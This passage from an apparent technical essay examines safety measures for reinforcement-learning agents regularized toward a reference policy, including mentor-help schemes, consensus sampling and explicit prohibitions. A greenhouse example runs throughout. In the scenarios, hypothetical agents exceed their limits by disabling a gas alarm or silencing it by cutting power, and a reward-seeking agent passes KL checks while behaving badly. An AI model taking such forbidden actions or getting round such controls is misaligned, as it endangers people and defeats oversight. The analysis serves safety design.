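Asking the owner can also remove a zero that shouldn't be there. If the log contains no valve closures, some plausible model will probably give shutting the valve zero probability, which forbids it. But if the agent asks during a leak and the owner shuts the valve, that rules out every model that gave this action zero probability. The new probability then comes from what a trusted person did, whereas a uniform mixture would have raised the alarm's probability by the same amount as the valve's. This works only if the owner answers before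 the gas builds up.

Cohen and colleagues prove that requests for help become rarer over time. The sum over all steps of the cubed probability of asking has a finite expected value, at most

|A|·α⁻³·(24/w + 12).

For five actions and the values of w and α above, this is about 10³², so the bound is not useful for any realistic run. The simulation was far more encouraging. An imitator learned to recommend restaurants to three fussy clients of a travel agency, starting with about half a million possible models of the human agent. Over 32,768 steps, about 12,300 of which needed a recommendation, it asked for help 487 times on average, and no client left in any of the 20 runs.

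The guarantee requires the true policy to be among the models considered from the start, which Cohen and colleagues accept is often unrealistic. Nobody yet knows how to compute a good approximation for large models. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* suggests an ensemble of models as a possible step, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse using one where catastrophe is possible unless there is strong reason to believe it covers all the relevant possibilities.

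*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) gives a related method that can run on existing models. The method draws a candidate from a randomly chosen model and accepts it with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest probabilities the models assign it, divided by the average of all their probabilities. After a fixed number of rejections, it abstains. With s = 1 and the three greenhouse models, it would abstain 25% of the time if allowed one try and 6% if allowed two, and would never disable the alarm.

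The method is more likely to abstain on long outputs. Kalai and colleagues warn that even harmless language models may overlap very little. Suppose we take the lowest probability that any of the models gives each possible token, and these sum to 0.75 at each of 100 independent steps. The same sum over whole sequences would be 0.75¹⁰⁰, or about 3 × 10⁻¹³, and the method would almost always abstain.

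In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) keep the idea of asking for help but drop the KL cost. Their agent receives rewards between 0 and 1 but believes that a reward as low as −L is possible. In a novel situation it can't rule out that loss, so its predicted value falls, and when that value is below a threshold, the agent hands control to a trusted mentor. They prove that if L is large enough, the agent never causes an event with a short description until a mentor has caused it. The required L doubles with each extra bit in the description.

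This agent also forgoes useful new actions because it doesn't distinguish good novelty from bad, as Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge. In the LessWrong discussion of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one commenter objects that such a plan works only until someone wants an AI to do what people can't. Another argues that people can often judge results they couldn't achieve themselves. For example, they could reward an AI for curing malaria even if the cure involved steps that no person would have taken. The pessimistic reference would forbid those steps, as would the zero probabilities in the original reference, so the case for admitting new actions remains.

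### Whether the zeros were ever there

The objection to smoothing applies only if the original reference contains zeros. A reference built from logged action frequencies does, but a language model ordinarily gives every token some probability, so smoothing has no absolute prohibition to remove. Even the strange text that Kwa and colleagues found by searching for high rewards had a finite negative log-probability of about 1,340 nats over at most 133 tokens, or roughly 10 nats per token.

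Smoothing may not reduce the KL penalty on such texts by much. Mixing in a uniform distribution over a 50,000-token vocabulary with ε = 0.01 caps the penalty at 15.4 nats per token. That is above the average in that text, so smoothing would mainly affect the few tokens with penalties well above the cap. The effect is much larger in the greenhouse example, where the same ε makes infinite penalties finite.

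The silent teacher example shows that a reference without zeros can permit unwanted behaviour at a low KL divergence. Another LessWrong commenter suggests checking that an agent's output looks normal both token by token and in summary. A second KL cost on summaries of the same model's texts would not tighten a KL budget, because by the data-processing inequality an agent within 10 nats on whole texts is also within 10 nats on their summaries. The check could help if it used a separate reference, such as a model trained on summaries of real lessons, that gave silent teachers a much lower probability.

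### Separate prohibitions and selective floors

A designer can prohibit actions directly instead of relying on the log. The owner can remove disabling the alarm from the agent's list of actions, and set a minimum reference probability only for actions that someone has vetted. In the earlier example with the faulty reward, suppose shutting the valve gets a reference probability of 0.01 and disabling the alarm gets zero. The agent then shuts the valve 99.6% of the time during a leak and never disables the alarm, however much the reward function overvalues doing so.

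Explicit prohibitions also rule out harmful actions that appear in the log. If the earlier controller had disabled the alarm once in 10,000 steps, setting the probability of that action to zero and rescaling the rest would reduce the KL cost of every other action by only 0.0001 nats.

If forbidding an action is impractical but the designer knows it is riskier than the others, giving it a lower floor provides some protection. With a reference probability of 0.01 for the valve and 0.00001 for the alarm, the reward function would have to overvalue the alarm by 6.91λ relative to the valve before the agent became equally likely to choose either. This margin is finite, so it helps only if the designer has some idea of how large the errors in the reward can be.

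Explicit prohibitions require the designer to know what to forbid. Forbidding the "disable the alarm" command achieves little if the agent can silence the alarm by cutting the power. A selective floor helps because an unlisted command that never appears in the log keeps probability zero. If the reference is a language model, unlisted harmful texts still have positive probability, so the designer needs another safeguard.

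Prohibiting an outcome instead of a command would rule out every way of reaching it, but a KL cost on next states may be unable to prohibit the outcome. If the alarm sometimes fails by itself, a silent alarm has positive probability under the passive dynamics, and the agent can make it more likely at a finite KL cost. The owner would need a separate rule against any action that raises that probability.

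People can also enforce prohibitions while the agent learns. Ebtekar and Cohen describe an earlier method in which a human overseer blocks catastrophic actions until a model trained on those decisions can take over. The overseer has to recognise each dangerous action, whereas a mentor only has to know one safe thing to do. A designer could use both, with an overseer blocking known dangers and the agent asking for help before doing anything nobody has vetted.

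An action vetted for one situation may be unsafe in others. Shutting the gas valve stops a leak, but on a freezing night it also turns off the heating and may kill the plants. If shutting the valve has a reference probability of 0.01 in every state, and the agent mistakenly values it at 10 units on such a night, the agent will shut the valve 99.6% of the time. The owner can apply the 0.01 floor only when the detector finds gas, and leave the reference probability at zero otherwise. The detector then has to be reliable, and the agent should not be able to set it off with any permitted action.
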